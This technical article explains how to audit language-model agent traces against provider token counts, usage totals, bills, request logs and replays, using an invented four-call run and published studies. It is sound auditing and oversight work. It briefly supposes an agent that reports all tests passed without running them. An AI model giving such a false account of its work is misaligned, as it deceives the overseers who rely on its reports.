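# Checking agent traces against provider token counts, billing records and replays

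## What an agent trace records, and which other records exist of the same run

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task. The model reads a task description, requests an action such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and requests further actions until it gives an answer. A run is one execution of an agent on a task, and an agent trace is the stored record of a run. The trace contains prompts, responses, tool calls, tool results, and metadata such as times and token counts. Developers read traces to find bugs, evaluators read them to see how an agent got its score, and auditors read them after something has gone wrong.

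In most agents, the harness writes the trace. The harness is the program around the model that builds each prompt, executes the tools and decides what to keep. A fault in it can therefore change what the model receives without leaving any sign, because a trace that lacks part of a prompt looks the same as the trace of a run with a shorter prompt. Protection against later tampering also seems rare. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no mention of signing or tamper-evidence in the descriptions of the recording systems they compared. They conclude that a trace is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it.

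A reader can check the harness's trace against other evidence of the same run. The company that runs the model counts tokens and sends a bill, and a server on the network path may store the requests. Anyone with the right files can also rebuild a prompt or replay the run.

### A run, call by call

Most runs consist of many calls to the model, and the harness builds a new prompt for each one. Two equations in *Agent Lightning v1.0* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a framework for training models inside their harnesses, describe the construction. In slightly simplified notation:

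*C* = Context(*s*)

*p* = Tok(Template(*C*))

Here *s* is the internal state of the harness. The harness uses it to assemble *C*, a list of messages containing, in order, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the user's request, and whatever the model and the tools have produced so far. The harness sends this list, along with definitions that give each tool's name, purpose and parameters, to the provider, the company or server that runs the model and returns its responses. A chat template turns the messages and tool definitions into a single text, with markers around each message. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the numbered word pieces that the model processes. The result, *p*, is the rendered prompt.

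The provider decodes the model's response tokens into text and returns it with a usage record, which gives the token counts for that call. The input count covers the prompt, including any cached input tokens, which the provider reuses from an earlier call and reports and prices separately. The output count includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its answer. Providers bill for reasoning tokens but often hide or summarise their text.

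If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the response and the tool result to the message list, and sends the whole list again. With Anthropic's Claude API, for example, the caller supplies the earlier turns of the conversation with every request. A file the model opened at the start of a run is therefore part of every later prompt unless the harness removes it.

An invented run of four calls illustrates the growth. The figures are the sizes in tokens that a harness would log, including the message markers.

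| Call | Logged items added before the call | Size of the logged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | system prompt 1,200; tool definitions 800; user message 100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | response 150; tool result 900 | 3,150 |
| 3 | response 200; tool result 4,000 | 7,350 |
| 4 | response 100; tool result 250 | 7,700 |

The response to call 4 is the final answer and is not part of any prompt. The trace holds 7,700 tokens of distinct input, but the four prompts total 20,300 tokens because the system prompt and tool definitions appear in all four, the first tool result in three, and the 4,000-token result in two.

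Real harnesses often don't keep a single growing message history. They may start subagents with their own histories or replace a long history with a summary. He et al. tried to join the calls of each run into one continuous token sequence. In their coding-agent experiments, this worked for only 36% of runs on average, and a run yielded an average of 2.4 separate sequences. Subagents and summaries partly explain this, as does retokenization, in which tokens are decoded to text and the text is encoded again, which may yield different tokens.

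### Where software can write the trace

A prompt takes three forms on its way to the model, and a program can record any of them: the harness's message list, the serialized request sent to the provider, and the token sequence. The message list is the easiest to read but the least like the model's actual input. Only the party that runs the tokenizer can record the exact token sequence, and for a closed commercial model that is the provider.

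Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can record the first two forms in one log. In UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the entry for a model call has fields for the message list and the available tools, and a separate field for the raw call to the provider's interface. UK AISI's *Model APIs* explains that code specific to each provider converts Inspect's messages, tools and settings into the provider's own data structures for that call, and that this code may or may not return the raw request for the log.

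Even when a log includes raw model requests and responses, it usually holds only a sample of them. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error; a command-line flag extends this to every call. The rationale is that a few calls are enough to verify the payload without storing the rest. This works for an error present from the start, such as a missing system prompt, but does little for one that begins at the fortieth call, when the history has grown long and the harness starts to trim it. By contrast, the auditing framework in Hagar (2026), *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, logs both the assembled context and the serialized request.

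Records made at different points can disagree even when there is no bug. Some harnesses shorten the context before sending it. *TraceLite (2026)* found that 41.75% of the tool results in a set of coding runs shared lines with another result in the same run. Its method removes the overlap and discards results from before the agent edited the code. If a harness used this method but logged the full history, the trace of a late call would contain text that was no longer in the prompt.

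The chat template can change the history too. He and colleagues observed that the template of Qwen, a family of open models, can remove a marker of the model's thinking from an earlier turn. They also describe how software that extracts tool calls from a response may repair broken syntax or reformat the arguments before the harness gets them. Even a harness that logs every character it receives will then store something slightly different from what the model generated.

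Recording software adds gaps of its own, many of them deliberate. OpenTelemetry is a common standard for monitoring software, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to language models. In its April 2026 text the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are bulky and often sensitive. Users can opt in, but the tool definitions are a separate choice, and the text recommends leaving them out by default. With messages on and definitions off, a trace of the invented run would lack 800 tokens from every prompt, 3,200 in all. The conventions also let software truncate messages, and they allow a hook, a piece of custom code, to modify the content first, in which case the trace should hold the modified version. (OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to a repository of their own.)

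A trace can also be changed after the run. *TraceSIR (2026)*, a system that analyses traces, first replaces overlong thoughts, actions and tool results with shorter abstractions, so an analyst who keeps only its output no longer has the original. Inspect lets a user read a log, edit it and write it back. Its function for changing scores keeps the old value and records who made the change and why, but this history covers only scores, not messages.

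Users of hosted commercial agents may have hardly any trace to check. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) notes that they often get the final response without the sequence of internal tool calls.

### Trace fidelity

Trace fidelity is how closely a trace matches what the model received and produced and what the tools did. A trace is less faithful when it omits or alters something that happened, or includes something that didn't happen.

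An omission is something that reached the model or happened in a tool but is missing from the trace. It may be a whole message or the end of a long one. If the harness in the hypothetical run logged its system prompt and then inserted a note about the user's preferences, the note would be an omission. An alteration is an item that the trace records with different content. For example, the harness might blank out a password when it logs the 900-token tool result, although the model received the password in clear text. An invention is anything in the trace that no model received or produced and no tool did. The usual cause is probably more mundane than fraud. If the harness sends a shortened prompt but logs the full history, that history counts as an invention for that call, although every line of it is genuine and appeared in an earlier prompt.

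An omission makes the logged prompt shorter than the real one, an invention makes it longer, and an alteration may leave its length unchanged. Readers can allow for missing tool definitions if the format's documentation mentions the exclusion, but if they assume the trace is complete, they will misjudge what the model had to work with.

Fidelity is a separate question from whether a model's written explanation reflects the computation behind its answer. A trace can reproduce the model's stated reasoning exactly even when that reasoning is a poor account of why the model acted. Wang and colleagues class links that rest on a stated rationale as "declared", their weakest category, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Comparing the trace with a token count or a request log cannot show whether the stated reasoning is accurate.

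A faithful trace can still contain a false final report. Suppose an agent writes that all tests passed when it never ran them. A faithful trace contains that sentence but no test command, so a reader can tell that the report is false. If the trace is unfaithful, the missing command doesn't show this, because the harness may have failed to log it.

Research results can depend on inferring that an agent never saw a value because the value is missing from its log. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence (2026)* studied agents that answer questions by running simulation software. It used the stored logs to determine whether a simulation had printed the right value, whether the agent then had that value in view, and whether the agent chose the matching answer. It labeled correct answers without the value in view "unsupported" and treated them as guesses or nearest-option picks. If a log had lost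 a tool result, a well-supported answer could be labeled unsupported.

### The other records of the run

The records below differ in who makes them and in how much they depend on the harness or the trace itself. Comparing the trace with another record will not reveal an error that both contain.

| Record | Who makes it | What it shares with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Usage record | the provider, for each call | nothing in the counting, but the harness often copies the numbers into the trace |
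| Bill | the provider, for an account over a period | nothing on the harness side; probably the same token counter as the usage record |
| Request log | the provider or a gateway | anything the harness changed before it sent the request |
| Rebuilt prompt | the checker, from logged messages and the chat template | every error in the logged messages |
| Recorded-response replay | the checker, with the harness and stored responses | the harness code and the stored responses |
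| Action replay | the checker, in a fresh copy of the environment | the logged list of tool calls |
| Live rerun | the checker, with new model calls | the harness code and the task set-up |

The usage record is the most readily available of these. The provider counts the tokens it receives, regardless of what the harness logged. The residual is the provider's count minus the count recomputed from the logged prompt. The count a reader sees can be less independent than the provider's original count, because the recording software may have calculated it. OpenTelemetry specifies that the input total should include cached tokens, and that the recording software should add up the kinds of token when a provider returns them separately. A mistake in that addition would look like a mistake in the trace.

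Token counts and bills are also separate records, even when they come from the same company. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a service that takes the same inputs as a real request and estimates the number of tokens in the message. It says the count may include tokens that Anthropic adds for its own purposes and does not bill.

A request log is a record of model requests that the provider or a gateway keeps outside the harness. A gateway is a server that forwards requests from the harness to the provider and can record them. NVIDIA's *Model-call capture* describes a similar recorder at the model server of NeMo Gym, the company's software for running and evaluating agents. The recorder stores requests, responses and token usage. It captures tool results only as the harness includes them in requests, so if the harness garbled a result before sending it, the request log and the trace would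 contain the same garbled version.

A request log can also omit calls that took place. NeMo Gym assigns a call to a run by a prefix that the caller puts in the address. If a call lacks the prefix, the server forwards it without recording it. If the recorder fails, the model request still goes through.

A checker rebuilds the prompt by applying the chat template and tokenizer to the logged messages, so the result lacks anything missing from the log. The rebuilt prompt adds no outside evidence by itself, but it becomes useful when compared with something the provider measured, such as the input token count.

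Different kinds of replay test different things. A recorded-response replay runs the harness again with the stored model and tool responses in place of live ones, which tests whether the harness builds the prompts in the trace when given those responses. An action replay executes the recorded tool calls again in a fresh copy of the environment, which tests the logged tool results. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* reports an action replay that restored the input files and re-ran 11,007 simulator calls. It compared the last output with the stored report for 5,009 runs. The two were identical in 4,971 runs and differed only in the order of lines in the rest. Simulator calls are a favourable case for this test because the same simulator with the same files and database should print the same numbers, whereas a web search repeated a month later may return different results.

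A live rerun repeats the task with new model calls. It depends least on the trace, but its result is the hardest to interpret because the model may take a different path. Baltes and colleagues note that identical prompts can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. They attribute this to how servers batch requests, rounding in graphics processor arithmetic, and how some models route tokens internally.

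## Comparing the logged prompt with the provider's input-token count

If a trace contains everything the model received, the number of tokens in a logged prompt should be close to the number the provider reported for that call. The comparison needs only the trace, the usage record of each call and a way to count tokens, so a reader can carry it out long after the run. For call *k*, let *R*ₖ be the provider's input count and *L*ₖ the count recomputed from the logged prompt. The residual is

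*r*ₖ = *R*ₖ − *L*ₖ

The residual (the provider's count minus the logged prompt's count) is positive when the trace omits text that was sent and negative when it includes text that wasn't, such as text the harness cut before sending. Before inferring either error from the residual, a checker has to make sure the two counts cover the same things.

### Adding up the provider's figures

Caching can produce a false alarm thousands of tokens in size. Some providers include cached input tokens in their input total, and others list them beside it. Many also distinguish cache reads, the tokens they reuse from an earlier call, from cache writes, the tokens they store for later reuse. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), a study of how agents manage long histories, gives a conversion: uncached input equals total input minus cache reads minus cache writes. The study excluded cache reads from its main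 measure of token use. A trace checker needs the opposite conversion, because the model receives the cached tokens along with the rest of the prompt. For a provider that lists the three figures separately:

total input = uncached input + cache reads + cache writes

If the provider's input figure already includes the cached tokens, the checker should leave it alone.

A checker can easily leave out cached tokens or count them twice. In call 2 of the invented run, the logged prompt has 3,150 tokens and the provider counted 3,162. If the provider reused all 2,112 tokens of call 1 and lists them separately, its record shows 1,050 uncached and 2,112 cached tokens. A checker who reads only the first figure gets a residual of −2,100 and concludes that most of the prompt never arrived. If the provider instead reports 3,162 as its input total and the checker adds the cached tokens again, the residual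 is +2,124.

Real logs contain more extreme cases. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 in the simplest harness, on the easier questions, the log's input column averages 0.0 thousand tokens per attempt. The same attempts averaged 143,400 tokens of cache reads and 12,800 of cache writes, so the prompts in an average attempt totaled about 156,000 tokens.

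The evaluation framework may convert the provider's figures before recording them in the trace. Adding the columns usually shows which convention the trace follows. If input, output and cached tokens together equal the reported total, the columns don't overlap and the checker should add them. If input and output alone equal the total, the input figure already includes the cached tokens. In Starace's averages, the four columns add up to the total, within rounding, for the three Claude models and for GPT-5.5. A trace can also contain a wrong usage figure, which has to be checked against totals and bills.

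### Counting the logged prompt

The recomputed count has to cover everything in the request, including material the model has seen before. The input to call *n* has four parts:

*I*ₙ = *U*ₙ + *T*ₙ + *A*ₙ + *X*ₙ

*U* is new text from the user and *T* is new tool output. *A* is material the harness supplies around the conversation, such as the system prompt, tool definitions and instruction files. *X* is replay, meaning everything the harness sends again from earlier calls, including the model's own responses. The output of a call consists of ordinary text, tool calls and reasoning tokens.

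In the invented run, the user's text accounts for 100 of the 20,300 logged input tokens, the surrounding material for 2,000 and the tool output for 5,150. Replay accounts for the other 13,050, or 64%. A checker who counted each logged item once would get 7,700 tokens and wrongly conclude that 12,600 were missing from a faithful trace.

A user who has the trace can reconstruct replay by repeating the logged items in the right calls, but some of what the provider counts isn't available to the user. A provider can add its own instructions or policy text to a prompt, and it may not publish the format it uses to turn the request into tokens. It may also withhold the text of the model's reasoning, in which case the user can't recount those tokens. The user also can't see how the provider decides what to cache, although those decisions affect only the split between the columns and not their sum.

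The checker can use a local tokenizer to get the tokens themselves. *Tokalator* (Farajijobehdar, Köseoğlu Sarı and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor extension that shows programmers how much of a model's context they have used, and surveys the available tools. OpenAI publishes a library with its models' vocabularies, and Anthropic has a tokenizer package with its own vocabulary. Google now includes a local tokenizer in its software development kit, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries.

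Token counts are less precise when made with the wrong vocabulary or with none. To keep their extension small, Farajijobehdar and colleagues estimate tokens for Google's models at about four characters each. They measured a mean absolute error of 10–15% on English code and 15–32% on languages with less training data, such as Turkish. On the 7,700 logged tokens of call 4 in the invented run, an error of 10–15% is 770 to 1,155 tokens, which is small enough to notice a missing file but too large to notice a missing paragraph.

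A tokenizer counts only the text it gets, so the checker needs to give it the rendered prompt. For an open model, the checker can render it by applying the chat template. For a closed model, a counting endpoint such as Anthropic's token-counting service is usually the better choice.

OpenAI's *Get input token counts* describes an endpoint that accepts text, images, files, and items such as tool calls and their outputs. OpenAI describes the result as the request's input token counts, whereas Anthropic calls its own count an estimate. These descriptions are weak evidence of how precise the counts are, but a checker can test precision by submitting a few known prompts to the counting endpoint, sending the same prompts to the model and comparing the two numbers.

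The endpoint gives the right answer only if the checker submits the request the harness sent, with the same settings. OpenAI's reference shows several ways to go wrong:

- A request can name a stored conversation by its identifier, and OpenAI then places the earlier items before the new input. If the trace holds only the new input, the recomputed count will be far too low.
- OpenAI adds the new input and output to the stored conversation after each response. If the checker submits the identifier after the run has ended, the count will also cover turns that came after the call in question.
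- Images and files have a detail setting. For files, the automatic setting means high-quality rendering on GPT-5.6 and later models, which may use more input tokens. The same logged document can therefore have different counts on different models.

Another disadvantage of a counting endpoint is that the checker must send the logged prompt, including any private data, back to the provider. The endpoint and the usage record also come from the same company and probably use the same tokenizer, so a tokenizer quirk would affect both counts and cancel out in the residual. This helps when checking a trace, but it makes the endpoint useless for checking whether the provider counts honestly.

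### Estimating the overhead

Even when a trace is faithful, the provider's input-token count is usually slightly higher than the logged prompt's token count. In the invented run, the difference is 12 tokens in the first two calls. The checker should estimate this overhead from calls whose content is known, for example with a short script that sends fixed prompts directly to the provider, using the same model, tools and settings as the harness.

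The test prompts should vary in length and in number of messages. If the residual stays the same, the overhead is constant and the checker can subtract it. If the residual rises with the number of messages, the local count probably leaves out the markers around each message. At four uncounted tokens per message, a history of 50 messages would have 200 tokens of overhead. A checker who expected 12 would suspect an omission.

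If the overhead is estimated from the first call of the run, anything missing from the log since the start is counted as overhead. Suppose the harness in the invented run never logged its 1,200-token system prompt but logged everything else correctly. The residual would be 1,212 tokens in every call, and a checker who took the first value as normal would find nothing wrong with the trace.

The gap between local and reported token counts can be large enough to make a working agent fail. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source command-line agent. Its harness monitors the size of the prompt and uses compaction, which shortens or summarises older material, before the prompt reaches the model's limit. Bui reports that local counts were systematically low, so compaction started too late and the context overflowed. The paper attributes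 the shortfall to the safety preambles, serialized tool definitions and internal formatting that the provider adds.

Even a small shortfall can have this effect. In the design Bui describes, compaction has several stages, and the last one, which summarises the conversation, begins at 99% of the limit. For a model with a 200,000-token limit, that is 198,000 tokens, so a local count more than 2,000 tokens too low would let the prompt overflow before the summary began.

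Bui's account explains why positive residuals are common, but it draws on one developer's experience with one system, and some of the extra tokens come from the harness rather than the provider. The harness supplies the tool definitions, and OpenDev has about 40 built in. A local count that omits them will be too low with any provider, so a checker should count them first and attribute only the remainder to the provider. The number of definitions can also change during a run. OpenDev adds definitions for external tools only after the agent discovers them, so if the trace lists definitions only at the start, the residual will jump when a new tool appears.

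Additions by the provider can only raise the reported count, so they can't explain a negative residual. Once the checker has ruled out a caching mistake and a poor tokenizer, a clearly negative residual is stronger evidence of a fault in the trace than a positive one of the same size.

OpenDev solved its problem by starting from the provider's count for the previous call. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a similar method in one agent, whose developers replaced a fixed characters-to-tokens ratio with a calculator that adjusts to the counts the provider reports. Such an estimate helps a harness stay within the limit, but a checker should not use it as the recomputed count. If the harness regularly adds 600 unlogged tokens, the estimate will come to include them, and the residual will shrink towards zero even though the trace still omits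 them.

### Comparing the rise between two calls

The residual for a single call shows the net effect of every fault up to that point. To find out when a fault began, the checker can compare the rise in the reported count with the tokens that the trace says the harness added:

*d*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) − (*L*ₖ − *L*ₖ₋₁)

This equals *r*ₖ − *r*ₖ₋₁, the change in the residual. As long as the logged history only grows, *L*ₖ − *L*ₖ₋₁ is the size of the new items, and a constant overhead cancels. The full figures for the invented run follow.

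| Call | Reported count | Recomputed count | Residual | Rise in reported count | Logged additions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,112 | 2,100 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3,162 | 3,150 | 12 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,862 | 7,350 | −3,488 | 700 | 4,200 | −3,500 |
| 4 | 4,812 | 7,700 | −2,888 | 950 | 350 | +600 |

The harness in this example made two errors. Before call 3 it cut the 4,000-token tool result to 500 tokens but logged the full result. Before call 4 it added 600 tokens that it never logged. The differences between consecutive residuals separate the two errors and give their sizes, whereas the residuals alone make call 4 look like a milder case of the error in call 3. Comparing run totals would be even less informative. The four residuals add up to −6,352 because the cut is counted twice, once for each prompt it affects, and the addition offsets part of it.

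The differences between calls also make a crude tokenizer more useful. Suppose the checker's estimate is uniformly 10% too low. The error on all of call 4 is then 770 tokens, more than the 600 that the harness added. But most of that error comes from text that was also in call 3, so it cancels when one call is subtracted from the other. That leaves an error of 35 tokens on the 350 new ones, which is small enough that the 600 added tokens are easy to detect.

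The checker can infer only part of what happened from these numbers. The −3,500 before call 3 means that at least 3,500 logged tokens were missing from the prompt, and more if the harness also added something. Everything in the log other than the new tool result comes to 3,350 tokens (3,150 from call 2 and 200 for the latest response). Even if all of those were missing, at least 150 tokens of the tool result must have been missing too. The checker can therefore be sure that the model didn't receive the tool result as logged, but not that the harness cut exactly 3,500 tokens from it, although that is the simplest explanation.

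The +600 before call 4 is even more ambiguous. The harness may have added an unlogged message or restored 600 tokens of the result it cut earlier. The checker needs a request log or the harness's source code to tell which happened.

The checker can often find a likely cause for a difference between the two counts in the agent's source code. OpenDev replaces older tool results with references of about 15 tokens when the prompt reaches 80% of the limit. If a trace kept the original results, each replacement would make the provider's count much lower than the logged prompt's. OpenDev also inserts short reminders as user messages just before a model call, for example when the agent is about to stop with tasks unfinished. If a trace omitted these, each reminder would make the provider's count slightly higher. In both cases, the change would coincide with an event that the checker can look up in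 the code.

Faults can also begin partway through a set of runs, when someone changes the harness. Starace added a rule that cut prompts to 200,000 tokens by dropping the oldest tool calls first, and applied it only when rerunning failed attempts. Anyone checking such a dataset would have to check the original attempts and the reruns separately, because a clean result for one batch doesn't show that the other is clean.

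### Matching calls and allowing for compaction

The comparison works only for two calls that share a history. If a main agent starts a subagent, the subagent's first prompt may be much shorter than the prompt before it, and the difference between their token counts is meaningless. Many coding runs contain more than one history, so the checker must first sort the calls by history.

Compaction makes the reported count drop partway through a history. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions with Claude and Codex, found compaction in 9.7% of sessions, with an average of 3.7 compactions in each of those. The rate was 4.5% for Claude and 18.4% for Codex, a difference *TraceLab* links to Codex's shorter context. Most compactions (86.5%) happened in the middle of a series of tool calls, so a reader can't expect a user message to mark the place.

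The reported count can fall when a summary replaces older messages. If the log records the summary and the shorter history, the recomputed count falls too and the residual does not change. If the log still lists the old messages as part of the prompt, the residual becomes strongly negative, correctly showing that the log includes messages the model no longer receives. A simpler check that adds up all the items logged so far gives a false alarm even when the log is correct, because prompts can shrink.

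*TraceLab* recognises compaction from the counts alone. The total input must fall by at least 64,000 tokens in one step, from a level at least 75% of the session's peak, and must not return to 75% of that level within three steps. The last condition also helps sort calls, because a count that drops and recovers at once may come from a side call with its own short history. These thresholds suit long sessions, but they would miss every compaction in a model whose whole context is smaller than 64,000 tokens. The cut in the invented run is also far too small to meet them.

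Compaction can also cause errors during a run. In some of Starace's attempts, Inspect had removed earlier tool calls that contained web addresses. Anthropic's web-fetching tool then returned an error code for an address missing from the earlier context, and the client software could not process that code. A reader with only the full history would have had trouble explaining the error, because the address appears there. A large negative residual at the same call would be evidence that compaction had removed it.

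### Images, hosted tools and an unexplained gap

Images are harder to count than text because a text tokenizer can't calculate how many tokens an image will use, which depends on the model and the detail setting. The checker can submit the image to a counting endpoint or accept one unexplained rise in the count when the image first appears. The image then stays in the history and affects the difference between consecutive calls again only when it is removed. This can happen during compaction. *Harness Engineering* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces images with a short marker before it requests a summary from the model.

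Hosted tools, such as web search, are harder to check because the provider runs them on its own servers while it handles a call. Their results can reach the model without passing through the harness, so the input may contain text that the harness could not log. Starace warns that their activity doesn't always appear in the usage fields either. A checker may therefore find a positive residual when the harness has no fault, or no residual when the trace is missing pages of search results that the model received.

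In Starace's data for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the total that the provider reports exceeds the sum of its input, output, cache-read and cache-write tokens, typically by 4,000 to 7,000 tokens per attempt. This mismatch is within the provider's own figures, and it is not a residual in the sense used here because nobody recounted the prompts. Starace considers it consistent with the use of Google's hosted search, whose tokens don't appear in any of the four columns.

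Hosted search could explain the gap in two of the three harnesses, which gave the model a search tool that used the provider's own search where available. The third and simplest harness gave it a browser run by Inspect instead. In Starace's table, the gap in that harness averages about 5,300 tokens per attempt on the easier questions and 5,700 on the harder ones, compared with 3,900 to 6,700 in the other two. Since the gap is just as large without hosted search, hosted search can hardly be the whole cause.

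Reasoning tokens could also explain the missing tokens, since the table has no column for them. Starace did not turn reasoning on, but the model may reason by default. If so, the missing tokens are part of the output and don't indicate whether the logged prompts were complete. We can't determine the cause from the data. This uncertainty is a reason to use the input count for each call instead of the grand total, which may include tokens unrelated to the prompt.

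The gap is between 1% and 5% of Gemini's total, depending on the harness and the difficulty of the questions. This is about as large as the combined effect of the two faults in the invented run. If a checker compared only run totals for such a model, an unexplained surplus could cancel out a shortfall of similar size, such as the 6,352 tokens missing from the prompts, and the checker would pass a trace with two serious errors.

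### Faults that leave the count unchanged

Comparing token counts reveals only differences in length, so replacing text with other text of the same token length leaves the residual unchanged. Misplacing a tool result in the history or swapping two results also leaves it unchanged.

Logging errors in opposite directions can cancel, and near the context limit they can do so systematically. For example, a harness that fills the prompt to a fixed size must drop about 600 tokens of older text when it inserts a 600-token message. If it logs neither step, the trace shows a prompt of the right length with the wrong contents, and the residual stays at its normal value. This is most likely late in a long run, when a reader most needs to know what was still in the model's context.

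The comparison misses changes that are smaller than the noise. A sensible threshold is the largest difference the checker found among the clean test calls, with some allowance for longer prompts. If clean calls vary by 20 tokens, the check will miss a 15-token omission, which is long enough to be an instruction not to touch a certain file. With the right tokenizer and template, the noise can be close to zero, and the checker might notice even a single missing word. This precision is easier to reach with open models, where a checker can also compare the prompts token by token.

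## Reconciling traces with usage totals and bills

A checker can compute a residual only for calls that appear in the trace. If the harness makes a call and never logs it, the checker has no prompt to count, and the residuals of the other calls can look normal. The provider still includes the missing call in the account's total. To find such calls, a checker can add up the usage records in the trace and compare the sum with the provider's total for the same period.

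### Usage records, usage totals and charges

A usage record covers one call, while a usage total covers all the calls made in some period by an organisation, by a project or with an API key (the credential a program sends with each request). A charge is the amount the provider bills. Many apparent discrepancies come from comparing different kinds of figures.

Providers report usage totals by time interval. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes totals per minute, hour or day, which customers can split by API key, workspace, model and service tier. Anthropic now calls this interface legacy and directs new users to a successor. OpenAI offers a similar report that also gives the number of requests. OpenAI's input total includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's report lists them separately, so the usual conversion applies.

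Charges are a poorer match for a trace because they follow rules that have little to do with what the model received. Anthropic's legacy cost report gives only daily figures, although its *Get Cost Over Time* offers hourly and per-minute figures to organisations on an Enterprise plan. Some charges don't correspond to any tokens. For example, Anthropic includes code execution in its cost report but not in its usage report. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* explains that a project can also show usage but no spending if the organisation has bought a Scale Tier allocation that covers the usage.

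A correct charge can match many different sets of calls. *Token Accounting Drift*, a tianpan.co blog post on the gap between logs and invoices, puts the price of cache reads at about a tenth of the standard input price. At that rate, 500 uncached input tokens cost about as much as 5,000 cached ones. A checker should therefore compare token counts before comparing charges.

An invoice may not contain enough detail to check. According to OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard*, invoices to Enterprise customers no longer list detailed API costs as of 1 April 2026, so customers export the breakdown themselves. To match the export to an invoice, they group it by line item, include every billed project and use the invoice's service dates in UTC.

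### Reconciling one run

A provider's totals don't identify runs, so the checker has to isolate each run, most simply by giving it its own API key and requesting the totals for that key. If several programs share a key, their calls are counted together. A project's total can also include prompts that people tried by hand in OpenAI's Playground, because OpenAI counts those tokens as ordinary API usage.

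The two records must also cover the same period. OpenAI displays its dashboard in UTC, and Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* starts each interval at a whole minute, hour or day in UTC. If a harness in New York logs local time in winter, every call after 7 p.m. belongs to the next day in the provider's report. The checker should also wait for the data to arrive. Anthropic gives a typical delay of five minutes, but its *Outage in usage reporting* (2026) records a failure on 26 February that lasted for hours. A provider total that is lower than expected is worth fetching again later.

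Where both records contain request IDs, the checker should match calls one by one, which shows exactly which calls are missing or duplicated. A tianpan.co post recommends doing this daily through the providers' usage interfaces, which it says offer data on individual requests. However, the reports documented by Anthropic and OpenAI return totals per interval, so matching by ID will usually require a request log from a gateway. With only the provider's totals, the closest substitute is to compare one-minute intervals, which may each contain a single call if the run is slow.

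The checker then compares the number of requests, each class of token and finally the cost. For the invented run, the first two comparisons give:

| | Sum of usage records in the trace | Provider's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Input tokens | 13,948 | 14,448 | 500 |

The provider received a call that the harness didn't log. If the four logged usage records are correct, the unlogged call's prompt had 500 tokens. It can't have been a repeat of a logged call, because the shortest logged prompt had 2,112 tokens. It was more likely a background call with its own short prompt.

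The request count helps distinguish a missing call from a wrong usage record. If the provider had counted four requests and 14,448 tokens, no call would be missing, and the extra 500 tokens would point to an error in the trace's usage records.

The comparison has to use the provider's token counts recorded in the trace. Recounting the logged prompts gives 20,300 tokens, 5,852 more than the provider's total. That difference combines the effects of the missing call, the shortened tool result, the unlogged message and the normal overhead, and a checker couldn't separate them.

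### LiteLLM's procedure and its 10% threshold

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that keeps its own tally of tokens and spending. LiteLLM's *Debugging a cost discrepancy* gives customers a procedure for finding out why this tally differs from the provider's bill:

1. Choose a period of at least seven days with steady usage, and set the same start and end on both dashboards.
2. Confirm that no program calls the provider directly, or filter the provider's dashboard by the key that LiteLLM uses.
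3. For each model, compare requests, input tokens, output tokens, cache reads and cache writes.
4. If any of these differs by more than about 10%, look for a fault in how LiteLLM reads the usage data.
5. If they all agree but the cost doesn't, look for a fault in the cost formula or an outdated price.

When the quantities disagree, LiteLLM's developers reproduce a single request and compare the raw usage record with what the gateway stored. For OpenAI, the gateway can also automatically compare its daily spending figures with the provider's and raise an alert when it has captured too small a share of the spending.

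LiteLLM justifies the threshold by noting that a call at 11:59 p.m. may fall on different days in the two systems, and that rounding can make token counts differ slightly. These are good reasons for tolerance when comparing a week of traffic across a whole account to find a broken category, but they don't justify the same tolerance for a single run.

In the invented run, the missing call accounts for only 3.5% of the provider's input total, so the token comparison would pass. The request count comparison would fail because one call in five is missing, but in a run of 100 calls, both comparisons would pass with a single call missing.

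If a run has its own key and no calls near the start or end of the period, its calls can't fall on different days in the two records. Rounding can still cause slight differences, but exact matches seem possible. gille-ai's *Claude Code's JSONL Logs Undercount Tokens by 100x*, a post marked as preliminary, describes a test in which a developer made four calls directly to Anthropic, costing one cent in total. All four token classes matched the billing export exactly. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a difference of several percent in an isolated run needs an explanation.

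### Sorting the remaining differences

After aligning the records, the checker can sort the remaining discrepancies into three classes. In the table, "billed" means a call appears in the provider's usage total, whether or not it led to a charge.

| Class | Possible fault in the trace | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Billed but unlogged | the harness left out a call | another program used the key; the recorder keeps only a sample; a failed attempt reached the provider before the retry |
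| Logged but unbilled | the trace contains a call that never happened, or the same call twice | the request failed on the way; the software reused a stored response; the call went to another account |
| Matched with different quantities | the trace has a wrong usage figure | the two records group token classes differently; the provider's total is wrong |

Background calls are a typical source of billed but unlogged tokens. copilot-session-usage's *How Cost Estimation Works* describes a tool that calculates the cost of GitHub Copilot sessions from the debug logs of the code editor VS Code. Copilot makes a separate model call to generate a title for the session. This call appears in the log files but not in the editor's debugging panel. In one session, the tool therefore counted one more call than the panel did, and that call used 441 input and 1,245 output tokens.

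A missing title is harmless because it doesn't affect the task. But the totals would look the same if the harness had called a second model to check the agent's work and acted on the reply, and a reader of the trace would want to know about that.

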